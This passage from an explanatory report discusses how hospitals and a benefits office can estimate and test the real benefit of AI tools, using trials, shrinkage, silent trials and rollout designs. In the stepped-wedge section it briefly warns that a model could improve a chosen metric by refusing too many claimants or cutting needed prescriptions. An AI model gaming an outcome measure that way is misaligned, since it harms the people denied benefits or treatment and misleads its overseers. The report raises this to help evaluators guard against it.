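A regulator or hospital could easily have reacted more strongly, because algorithm aversion grows once people have seen a system make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports a series of forecasting experiments. In some of them, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do.

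Some participants first watched a statistical model make such forecasts and saw how far off they were. Others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay should depend on the model's next forecasts or on a person's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

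Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, so the aversion is not a general dislike of machines. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight, and their accuracy suffered. The findings of aversion and appreciation are consistent if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust once they see it fail. A hospital might then accept a tool too readily at first and drop it too readily after one memorable error.

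In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Their adjustments tended to make the forecasts worse, but they still did better than people who rejected the model. This is an argument for leaving doctors some control over a tool even when it is more accurate than they are.

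Aversion can harm patients as much as excessive trust can, and it did among the doctors who used CORA. But it can be reasonable to stop using a system after one error. Participants in the forecasting experiments had evidence that the model was better at the task, whereas a hospital often has only the vendor's claims. An error may also be the first sign that a tool fails in a situation nobody tested, such as freeway closures in Waymo's case.

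### When a negative trial goes out of date

A sound trial can also lead an institution to wait too long if the tool improves faster than researchers publish. The benefits office that used a model to summarise medical evidence lost $2 per summary when 2% of the summaries contained a serious error, and would break even at 1.6%. Suppose new models halve the error rate every year. A trial that correctly found a loss would then be out of date after about four months. If the results appeared eighteen months after the trial, the error rate would have fallen to about 0.7%, and an office that rejected the current model because of the trial would give up about $4.50 per summary.

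Something like this may have happened with METR's programmers, who were slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but probably faster with those available a year later. A negative result stays valid for longer if the model's mistakes were not the main obstacle, as in Nairobi, where clinical officers often didn't act on good advice. An office that wants to disregard an old trial's result therefore needs to know why the tool failed and whether that problem has gone away.

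Rapid improvement is also an argument for patience. In *AI Chief* (Kayser, 2026), the Cleveland Clinic's digital chief calls today's AI "probably the most immature version that we're going to see". If so, a hospital that waits a year loses only that year's benefit from the current version, which may be the smallest benefit the technology will ever offer. Edward Maule, who runs information technology at the medical group Advocare, draws the opposite conclusion in Becker's Hospital Review's *Inside CIOs’ realistic view of AI*. He concedes that many products don't deliver what they promise, but argues that organisations should keep experimenting to be ready when the products become worth buying. Small pilots would provide most of that preparation without a full deployment.

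### What hospitals refuse and regret

Excessive caution is worth discussing because hospitals do not adopt every AI tool on offer. In October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other American health systems explained which uses of AI they still refuse to deploy (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*). WakeMed, a hospital system in North Carolina, had earlier said that it always kept a person between the AI and the patient, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*.

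Hospitals also drop tools that disappoint them. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, Bruce (2026) reported in November that health systems were abandoning tools that patients ignored or that Epic's products had made redundant. These included a virtual navigator and cameras for detecting falls. A tool that patients ignore is a clear case of an overestimated benefit, but such regrets mostly concern wasted money, so they are weak evidence about how carefully hospitals treat tools that could injure someone.

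Few executives publicly regret a tool they didn't buy, because the losses from going without it are hard to see. Aaron Miri of Baptist Health in Jacksonville, Florida, is an exception. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, he says his organisation "overindexed on caution" when it already had clear uses for AI. In the same article, John Brownstein of Boston Children's Hospital says that its urgency to innovate sometimes outpaced its diligence, and both may be right about their own hospitals.

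Other evidence from 2026 suggests that health systems are moving too fast. In *Health systems invest billions in AI* (Dyrda, 2026), senior doctors and nurses at major health systems said that investment in AI was outpacing strategic discipline. Becker's Hospital Review's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms* reports that more than 90% of health systems had deployed AI from outside vendors, but only 44% had a dedicated platform for testing it first. These percentages are rough because the underlying survey covered just over two dozen leaders, according to UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026). A hospital can also test a tool without a dedicated platform. The interviews and the survey suggest that hospitals vary widely, and that the same hospital may adopt one tool too quickly and another too slowly.

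### How to tell the cases apart

Whether to wait depends on four things: how large and certain the benefit is, whether the organisation can reverse the decision, how quickly harm would become visible, and how good the existing arrangement is. The first three largely determined whether the hospital in the earlier decision model should have tested its tool before deploying. The fourth is easy to forget when a vendor reports only the AI's performance.

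| Use | Benefit | Reversible? | When harm would show | What the AI replaces | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on city streets | Large and well measured | Yes | Within hours | Ordinary drivers | Expand |
| Waymo on freeways | Unmeasured | Yes | Within hours | Ordinary drivers | Fix the faults, then expand gradually |
| AI in Swedish breast screening | More cancers found; effect on deaths unknown | Yes, while there are enough radiologists | After about two years | Two radiologists | Adopt and track interval cancers |
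| AI Consult in Nairobi | Probably small, but cheap | Yes | Slowly, for rare harms | Clinical officers, often without a specialist | Use and keep measuring |
| AI that recommends decisions on benefit claims | Small | Less so as caseworkers lose skill | Perhaps never, if claimants don't appeal | Caseworkers who are right 90% of the time | Test first |

These conditions can change. A Swedish region could easily return to two readers in the first year, but not after it had spent a decade training fewer radiologists. Harm can also be found sooner if someone looks for it. A benefits office that reviewed a random sample of refusals every month could find mistakes without waiting for claimants to appeal.

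A weak existing service makes a mediocre tool more attractive, but only if the tool is better. In the study by Bean and colleagues, participants were better at naming a possible cause without a language model, so someone who feels ill at night and can't reach a doctor may be worse off asking a chatbot.

There is usually an option between full deployment and none. If the benefits office gives its model to half of its teams for two months, the other half goes without it. At the true benefit of five correct decisions a month, claimants lose about five correct decisions over the trial. If the vendor's promise of 40 a month were true, they would lose about 40. Before committing every future claimant to the model, the office can judge whether learning which figure is right is worth that loss.

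## How could evaluation produce better benefit estimates?

An organisation can improve its estimate of a tool's benefit well before it runs a trial. The methods below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so an organisation can reject a poor tool before paying for the later ones. The evidence covers each method separately, so it doesn't show how much using all of them would improve organisations' decisions.

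### Write down the expected benefit

The manager of the benefits office compared the model's 94% with the caseworkers' 90% and expected 40 more correct decisions a month. A proper statement of the benefit would have read: "Caseworkers with the model will decide 940 claims in 1,000 correctly, and will spend 83 hours checking its advice. If they spent those hours on second reviews instead, they would decide 910 correctly." This lowers the expected gain from 40 claims to 30 before anyone has run a test. A colleague could also challenge the assumption that caseworkers with the model will do as well as the model alone.

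Estimates of time saved also depend on whether the saving is measured as a share of one task or of the whole job. In the blog post *AI for Healthcare*, Reiter points out that if doctors spend a tenth of their time writing reports, an AI scribe that makes the writing 9% faster saves only about 1% of their time.

*The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) offers a template for such statements. For each task, users enter how often it comes up, a baseline and the result they expect with AI. For time savings, they also enter the minutes people will spend overseeing the AI, which the template subtracts. If a tool saves 12 minutes on each of 500 files a month but each file takes nine minutes to check, the template shows a saving of 25 hours a month, not 100. Users and developers each rate their confidence, and they can later compare the results with the forecast. The organisation should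 set the baseline at what it could achieve with the best alternative use of its money and staff, which may be better than its present performance.

Filling in the template takes little more than staff time. Lobentanzer is using it in projects where expectations are recorded in advance, but the paper doesn't compare those expectations with results, so there is no evidence yet that the template makes estimates more accurate.

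People easily forget to compare AI with the best alternative when everyone else seems to be buying it. In *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, a commentary published by the US National Academy of Medicine in June 2026, Estiri argues that business AI shows signs of a speculative bubble. Estiri expects the main harm to health care to be that hospitals spend money and clinicians' time on AI that they could have spent on something that helped patients. The commentary cites a survey in which chief executives said that only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return over three years, and a report that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI projects in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier.

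These figures concern companies' returns, so they are weak evidence about whether patients benefit. But Estiri's practical questions are useful whether or not the market crashes. One is whether a hospital has ever turned down a system that worked technically but lacked clinical evidence.

### Shrink the estimate towards past results

When a seller's study shows an unusually large benefit, the tool is probably better than average, but the study was probably lucky too. Shrinkage corrects for the luck by moving the estimate towards what similar tools have delivered:

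$$\text{revised estimate} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - m)$$

Here *x* is the study's estimate and *σ* is its standard error, the typical size of an error due to chance. *m* is the average true benefit of similar tools, and *τ* is the standard deviation of those benefits, a measure of how widely they vary. The formula assumes that the true benefits and the errors each follow a bell curve.

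Suppose similar tools improved results by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The seller's study shows an improvement of 30%, with a standard error of 10 points. The buyer should move only a fifth of the way from 5% to 30%, because 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2. The revised estimate is 5 + 0.2 × (30 − 5) = 10%.

If the seller's figure were exactly right, the tool would have to be five standard deviations better than average. If the true benefit is 10%, the tool is one standard deviation better than average and the study overestimated the benefit by two standard errors, which is much more plausible. An estimate from a larger study would deserve more trust.

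| Size of the seller's study | Standard error | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 10 points | 10% |
| 4 times as large | 5 points | 17.5% |
| 16 times as large | 2.5 points | 25% |

Shrinkage also reduces the optimizer's curse. The hospital that compared ten products, each truly worth 30, could expect the best-looking one to appear worth about 99. If it knew that such products were worth 30 on average, and assumed that their true values had a standard deviation of 15, it would shrink the 99 to about 37. It would then test the product instead of deploying it immediately.

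A hospital can find past results for tools that advise doctors. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* describes a 2020 analysis of 122 studies of such software. On average, the software raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by 5.8 percentage points, though results varied widely. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, the median gain in patients reaching a guideline's target was 3%. Those studies predate today's language models, so the hospital might reasonably assume a wider range of possible results for a new tool.

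There is good evidence that published results need shrinking. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) examined more than 20,000 medical trials and found that their statistical power was often low. Significant results from low-powered trials tend to be exaggerated, because such trials can reach significance only if their estimates are large. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation of a study with only 6% power, in which significant results overstated the true effect almost tenfold on average and about one in four pointed in the wrong direction. When power is below 50%, confidence intervals around significant results also contain the true effect less often than they should, according to *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020).

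Complete trial records can give much lower estimates of benefit than journals do, as evidence from outside medicine shows. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined "nudges", such as reworded letters that encourage people to take up a service. In academic journals, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points. This was about six times the average of 1.4 points in the complete records of two large American units that run such trials for governments. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' selective publication, made worse by small trials.

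The revised estimate depends on which past results the buyer uses. In the example, raising the average for similar tools from 5% to 10% gives a revised estimate of 14%, while widening their spread from 5 points to 15 instead gives 22%. The buyer should therefore choose the past results before seeing the seller's figure. Published averages may also be too high.

Shrinkage doesn't correct a study that measured the wrong thing. Microsoft surveyed 879 clinicians about its AI scribe, so chance error was probably small and the formula would barely change the claimed saving of five minutes. A hospital that distrusts such surveys has to account for its doubts separately, for example by using a larger *σ*.

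### Run the tool silently on local cases

An estimate based on other places can be wrong for a particular hospital, as Epic's first sepsis model showed. An organisation can test a tool on its own cases in a silent trial, also called shadow mode, where the tool processes real cases but decision-makers don't see its output. The organisation then compares the output with what happened.

Researchers at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, silently tested a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the test covered 1,052 admissions over six months, with monthly results. A British evaluation of AI for chest X-rays also began in shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*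 reports that managers could approve the test as an ordinary service evaluation because the AI could not affect anyone's care.

Silent trials can be much smaller than trials that measure effects on patients' health. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of sepsis cases a model catches, to within ten percentage points. If the share is around 60%, the hospital needs about 92 sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's 2021 study, 6.6% of hospital stays involved sepsis. At that rate, the hospital would need about 1,400 stays.

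*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployments for high-risk uses of language models too. These deployments take more work to evaluate because someone has to judge the text. The benefits office could ask senior caseworkers to decide 300 randomly chosen claims without seeing the model's recommendations. If their decisions are reliable, comparing them with the model's recommendations would measure its accuracy to within about three percentage points.

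According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an ethics board in the United States usually has to review a silent trial, often through a faster procedure, and decide whether the software is a medical device. Silent trials also raise a moral problem if the software detects a danger and nobody sees the warning. Hospitals have little agreed guidance to follow. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, cites 2026 research that found wide variation in how silent trials are run and reported.

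Many hospitals may also lack the staff. Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he did not believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm used in clinical care (quoted in Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025, *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a report from a summit organised by the medical journal *JAMA*). The examples from London suggest that this is too pessimistic for a single, narrow prediction, at least in a hospital with its own researchers.

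A silent trial can be used to rule out a bad tool but not to establish a benefit, because nobody acts on the tool's output. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats a silent trial as preparation for one that measures patients' outcomes.

### Test people and AI together

A hospital can know how accurate a tool is without knowing how its staff will respond to the tool's mistakes. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) reported the experiment with nursing students and nurses in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They propose "joint activity testing", in which staff judge realistic cases with and without the AI. The testers deliberately include some cases where the AI does well, some where it does moderately well and some where it fails, and they report the results for each kind separately.

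They also warn against simply patching each failure the test reveals. No test covers every situation, and a patch can add new faults. They would rather use the results to help staff recognise and recover from failures nobody predicted, as they explain in AI Frontiers.

Joint tests and silent trials complement each other because a joint test measures how people respond to right and wrong advice, while a silent trial measures how often the advice is right or wrong locally. For example, if a clinic's silent trial found that CORA was wrong twice as often as in the study, the clinic should expect about 75 extra correct answers per 1,000 instead of 118.

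Researchers can make joint tests more or less realistic. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), doctors treated a mannequin in a mock intensive-care ward while an experimenter played the nurse and a screen showed an AI's recommendations. Tests with written cases require fewer resources. If 20 caseworkers each judged 30 claims at 15 minutes a claim, the test would take 150 hours of their time, plus the work of preparing cases with known answers.

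There is strong evidence that people and AI have to be tested together. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes an analysis of 52 health care studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other, so a hospital should test the workflow it intends to use.

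There is less evidence that this method leads to better purchases. Morey and colleagues report that every tool they tested had significant vulnerabilities, though each had looked impressive alone, and that organisations used the results to accept, reject or improve the tools. But if every tool fails somewhere, finding a failure doesn't show which tools are worth having. An organisation also needs to know how common and serious the failures would be.

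### Introduce the tool in random order

Joint tests use invented or past cases, and people may behave differently at work. Large organisations often already introduce software one team at a time, so they can learn a great deal by randomising the order. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, gives every team the tool eventually. It adds a comparison group to the kind of trial release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

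Suppose the benefits office randomly divides its teams into four equal groups and gives the model to one more group every two months.

| Months | Claims decided with the model | Claims decided without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 3–4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5–6 | 1,500 | 500 |

If the office compares teams within the same two months, a new claim form or a busy season affects both sides equally. After six months, it would know the model's effect to within about 1.6 percentage points. If the true gain is 1.5 points, that would normally be precise enough to rule out the four points the vendor promised, but not to show that the model beats second reviews, which would add one point. The calculation assumes that claims handled by the same team are no more alike than other claims. If they are more alike, the office needs more data.

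The office should choose its main outcome before the evaluation starts, because otherwise it can pick whichever result looks best. It should also consider how a tool could improve that outcome without helping anyone. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* gives the example that software can look safer because it reduces prescribing, even if patients are losing treatment they need. Similarly, if the office measured only spending on wrongly approved claims, that spending could fall because the model refused too many people.

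A stopping rule states in advance what result would end the rollout. For example, the office might withdraw the model if a monthly review of 200 refusals finds more than ten serious errors that the model introduced. It might also limit the rollout to half of the teams unless the estimated gain exceeds one point. Estiri asks hospitals whether they can state such criteria for the systems they already use. *From model failure to system harm* points out that there is no universal threshold, because the acceptable error rate depends on the alternatives, staffing and purpose.

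Frequent checks make false positives more likely. If the tool has no effect and the office tests the accumulating results five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant effect at least once. The office should therefore require stronger evidence at each early check, except when it is looking for serious harm and would accept some false alarms.

### Keep measuring, including unaided skill

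Once every team has the tool, there is no comparison group. The office could keep one by randomly choosing 5% of claims for caseworkers to decide without the tool. Those decisions would also show whether the caseworkers' skill was fading.

If caseworkers decided 5% of claims without the model, an office handling 1,000 claims a month would get 600 unaided decisions a year, enough to measure unaided accuracy to within about 2.5 points. If that accuracy fell from 90% to 87%, the office would probably notice within a year. If the model truly raised accuracy by 1.5 points, the office would make about nine fewer correct decisions a year by not using it on these claims. The office would need to measure its caseworkers' accuracy before introducing the model, because otherwise it could mistake a decline in their skill for a growing benefit from the model.

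A hospital may not want to withhold a useful warning from randomly chosen patients. It can test doctors on past cases instead, although they may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

Few organisations seem to do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations that hospitals should assign responsibility for AI models and plan how to retire them, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor or retire models in practice. Angus and colleagues expect that, without new methods, hospitals will monitor many tools only for safety and compliance with procedures, not for whether they still help.

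### What reporting standards add

An organisation that relies on other people's studies needs to know exactly what those studies tested. Several reporting standards, which are checklists for researchers, cover different stages of medical AI research.

| Standard | Type of study | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development and testing of prediction models | Where the data came from, and tests on outside data |
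| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies of language models in health care | Details specific to language models, such as prompts and versions |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with clinicians | How people use the tool, and early signs of danger |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | The version tested, how people and the AI interacted, and how the AI's errors were handled |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes testing AI that helps choose heart drugs first on past data, then in a silent trial, then in a small study with clinicians, and finally in a randomised trial. It applies DECIDE-AI to the study with clinicians and CONSORT-AI to the randomised trial.

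These standards help a buyer judge whether a result applies to its own version of the tool and its own workflow. They don't require anyone to run a trial, and a perfectly reported study can show that a tool has no benefit. Researchers may also ignore them. Half of the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined did not specify the model version tested.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the European Union's AI Act and US rules mostly require control of risk. With some exceptions for medical devices and government agencies, they don't require proof that an AI tool leaves people better off than they would have been without it.

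The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the first of these duties now apply from December 2027. It also narrowed the duties for AI in regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, AI used in a product only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

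Once the duties apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. They will not have to show that a benefits office makes better decisions with the system than without it. The EU's separate law on medical devices goes further by requiring manufacturers to show that a device's clinical benefits outweigh its risks. But for diagnostic software, accurate information can count as the benefit.

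In the United States, the FDA requires assurance that medical devices are safe and effective, but Angus and colleagues noted in October 2025 that clearance doesn't necessarily require evidence of better patient outcomes. By then the agency had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations that found that prospective clinical trials supported fewer than 10% of the AI devices the agency had authorised. Many other tools don't need FDA review because American law excludes software for administration, general wellness and some kinds of advice to clinicians.

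The White House memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI comes closest to requiring proof of benefit, because agencies must write a benefit statement and run a test before they deploy AI for high-impact uses. But they can meet these requirements without a randomised comparison, and comparing AI with an agency's existing processes may be a weaker test than comparing it with the best alternative.

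An organisation can therefore comply with all of these rules and still have an inflated benefit estimate. But requiring proof of benefit for every tool would delay cheap and useful tools and favour companies that can afford trials. A regulator could limit the requirement to uses where errors do serious harm and are hard to notice, such as refusing disability benefits.

### Are trials too slow, too large and soon out of date?

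Angus and colleagues consider it impractical to test every AI tool with randomised trials as researchers currently run them, because each tool may have many uses and each use might need its own trial. They suggest building trials into hospitals' electronic records and using platform trials, which can test several tools within one continuing study. They also point out that companies in other industries, including insurers, routinely run quick randomised comparisons of their digital tools, while health systems rarely do.

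Trials can be fast when the outcome appears quickly. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial of Medly, an AI tutor, in English secondary schools. Teachers ran the trial through a website that randomly assigned each student to revise with Medly or in some other way for about 30 minutes a week. Students with Medly scored 13.95 out of 35 on a science test, compared with 11.39 for the others. The comparison was realistic because some of the other students used established revision websites.

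Running the trial quickly had drawbacks. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 31% did not take the second, and more were missing from the group without Medly. An AI marked the answers and the students' own teachers checked them. The test also closely matched the curriculum, so it may not predict exam results. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary and recommend repeating such trials across schools and versions, then combining the results. This approach works for a revision tool, but four weeks is too short to show whether a tool prevents strokes.

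Researchers can make some trials smaller by reusing data from earlier ones. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trial design for AI that identifies high-risk patients. Suppose a trial has already tested extra scans for women flagged by an old model. A new model will flag some of the same women, and the old trial shows how much the scans helped them. Researchers need new participants mainly to learn about the women flagged only by the new model.

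In a simulation of breast screening, this reduced enrolment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million. The saving depends on how often the models agree. Of the 5% of patients a new model ranked as highest risk, the older model had flagged between 2.5% and 64.8%, depending on the pair of models.

The method also requires that patients, treatments and outcomes stay similar, and that clinicians follow the AI's recommendations. The clinical officers in Nairobi fully followed only a fifth of the alerts that reviewers checked. Language models also produce free text, which makes it harder to tell whether two versions have given the same advice. Even with a saving of 46.6%, the trial Mateen described would still need about 74,000 patients, down from about 139,000.

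The most difficult objection is that the tool will have changed by the time the results appear. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) treats any substantial change to the model, its instructions or its data as a new version that needs local validation before clinical use. Validating each new version is feasible with a silent trial, which an organisation can repeat on stored cases in days once it has the correct answers. It is much harder with a randomised trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes a proposal to let models change during a trial, under the trial's supervision and with continuous monitoring. Such a trial measures the benefit of a service that keeps its model up to date, but it may have too few cases to evaluate each version.

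Old results may remain useful if the model was not the main obstacle to saving time. In 2022, Reiter's student measured a 9% reduction in report-writing time with an AI scribe, and the best scribe in the UCLA trial achieved a 9.5% reduction with much newer technology. The studies covered different doctors, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if checking the draft takes most of the time.

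An organisation can also shrink a new estimate towards an old result. Suppose the benefits office measured a gain of 1.5 points with last year's model, and thinks the new version's gain will typically differ from that by about two points. A small pilot of the new version shows a gain of five points, with a standard error of three. The formula then gives an estimated gain of about 2.6 points. If the office has reason to expect a much larger change between versions, it should assume a wider spread, which gives the pilot more weight.
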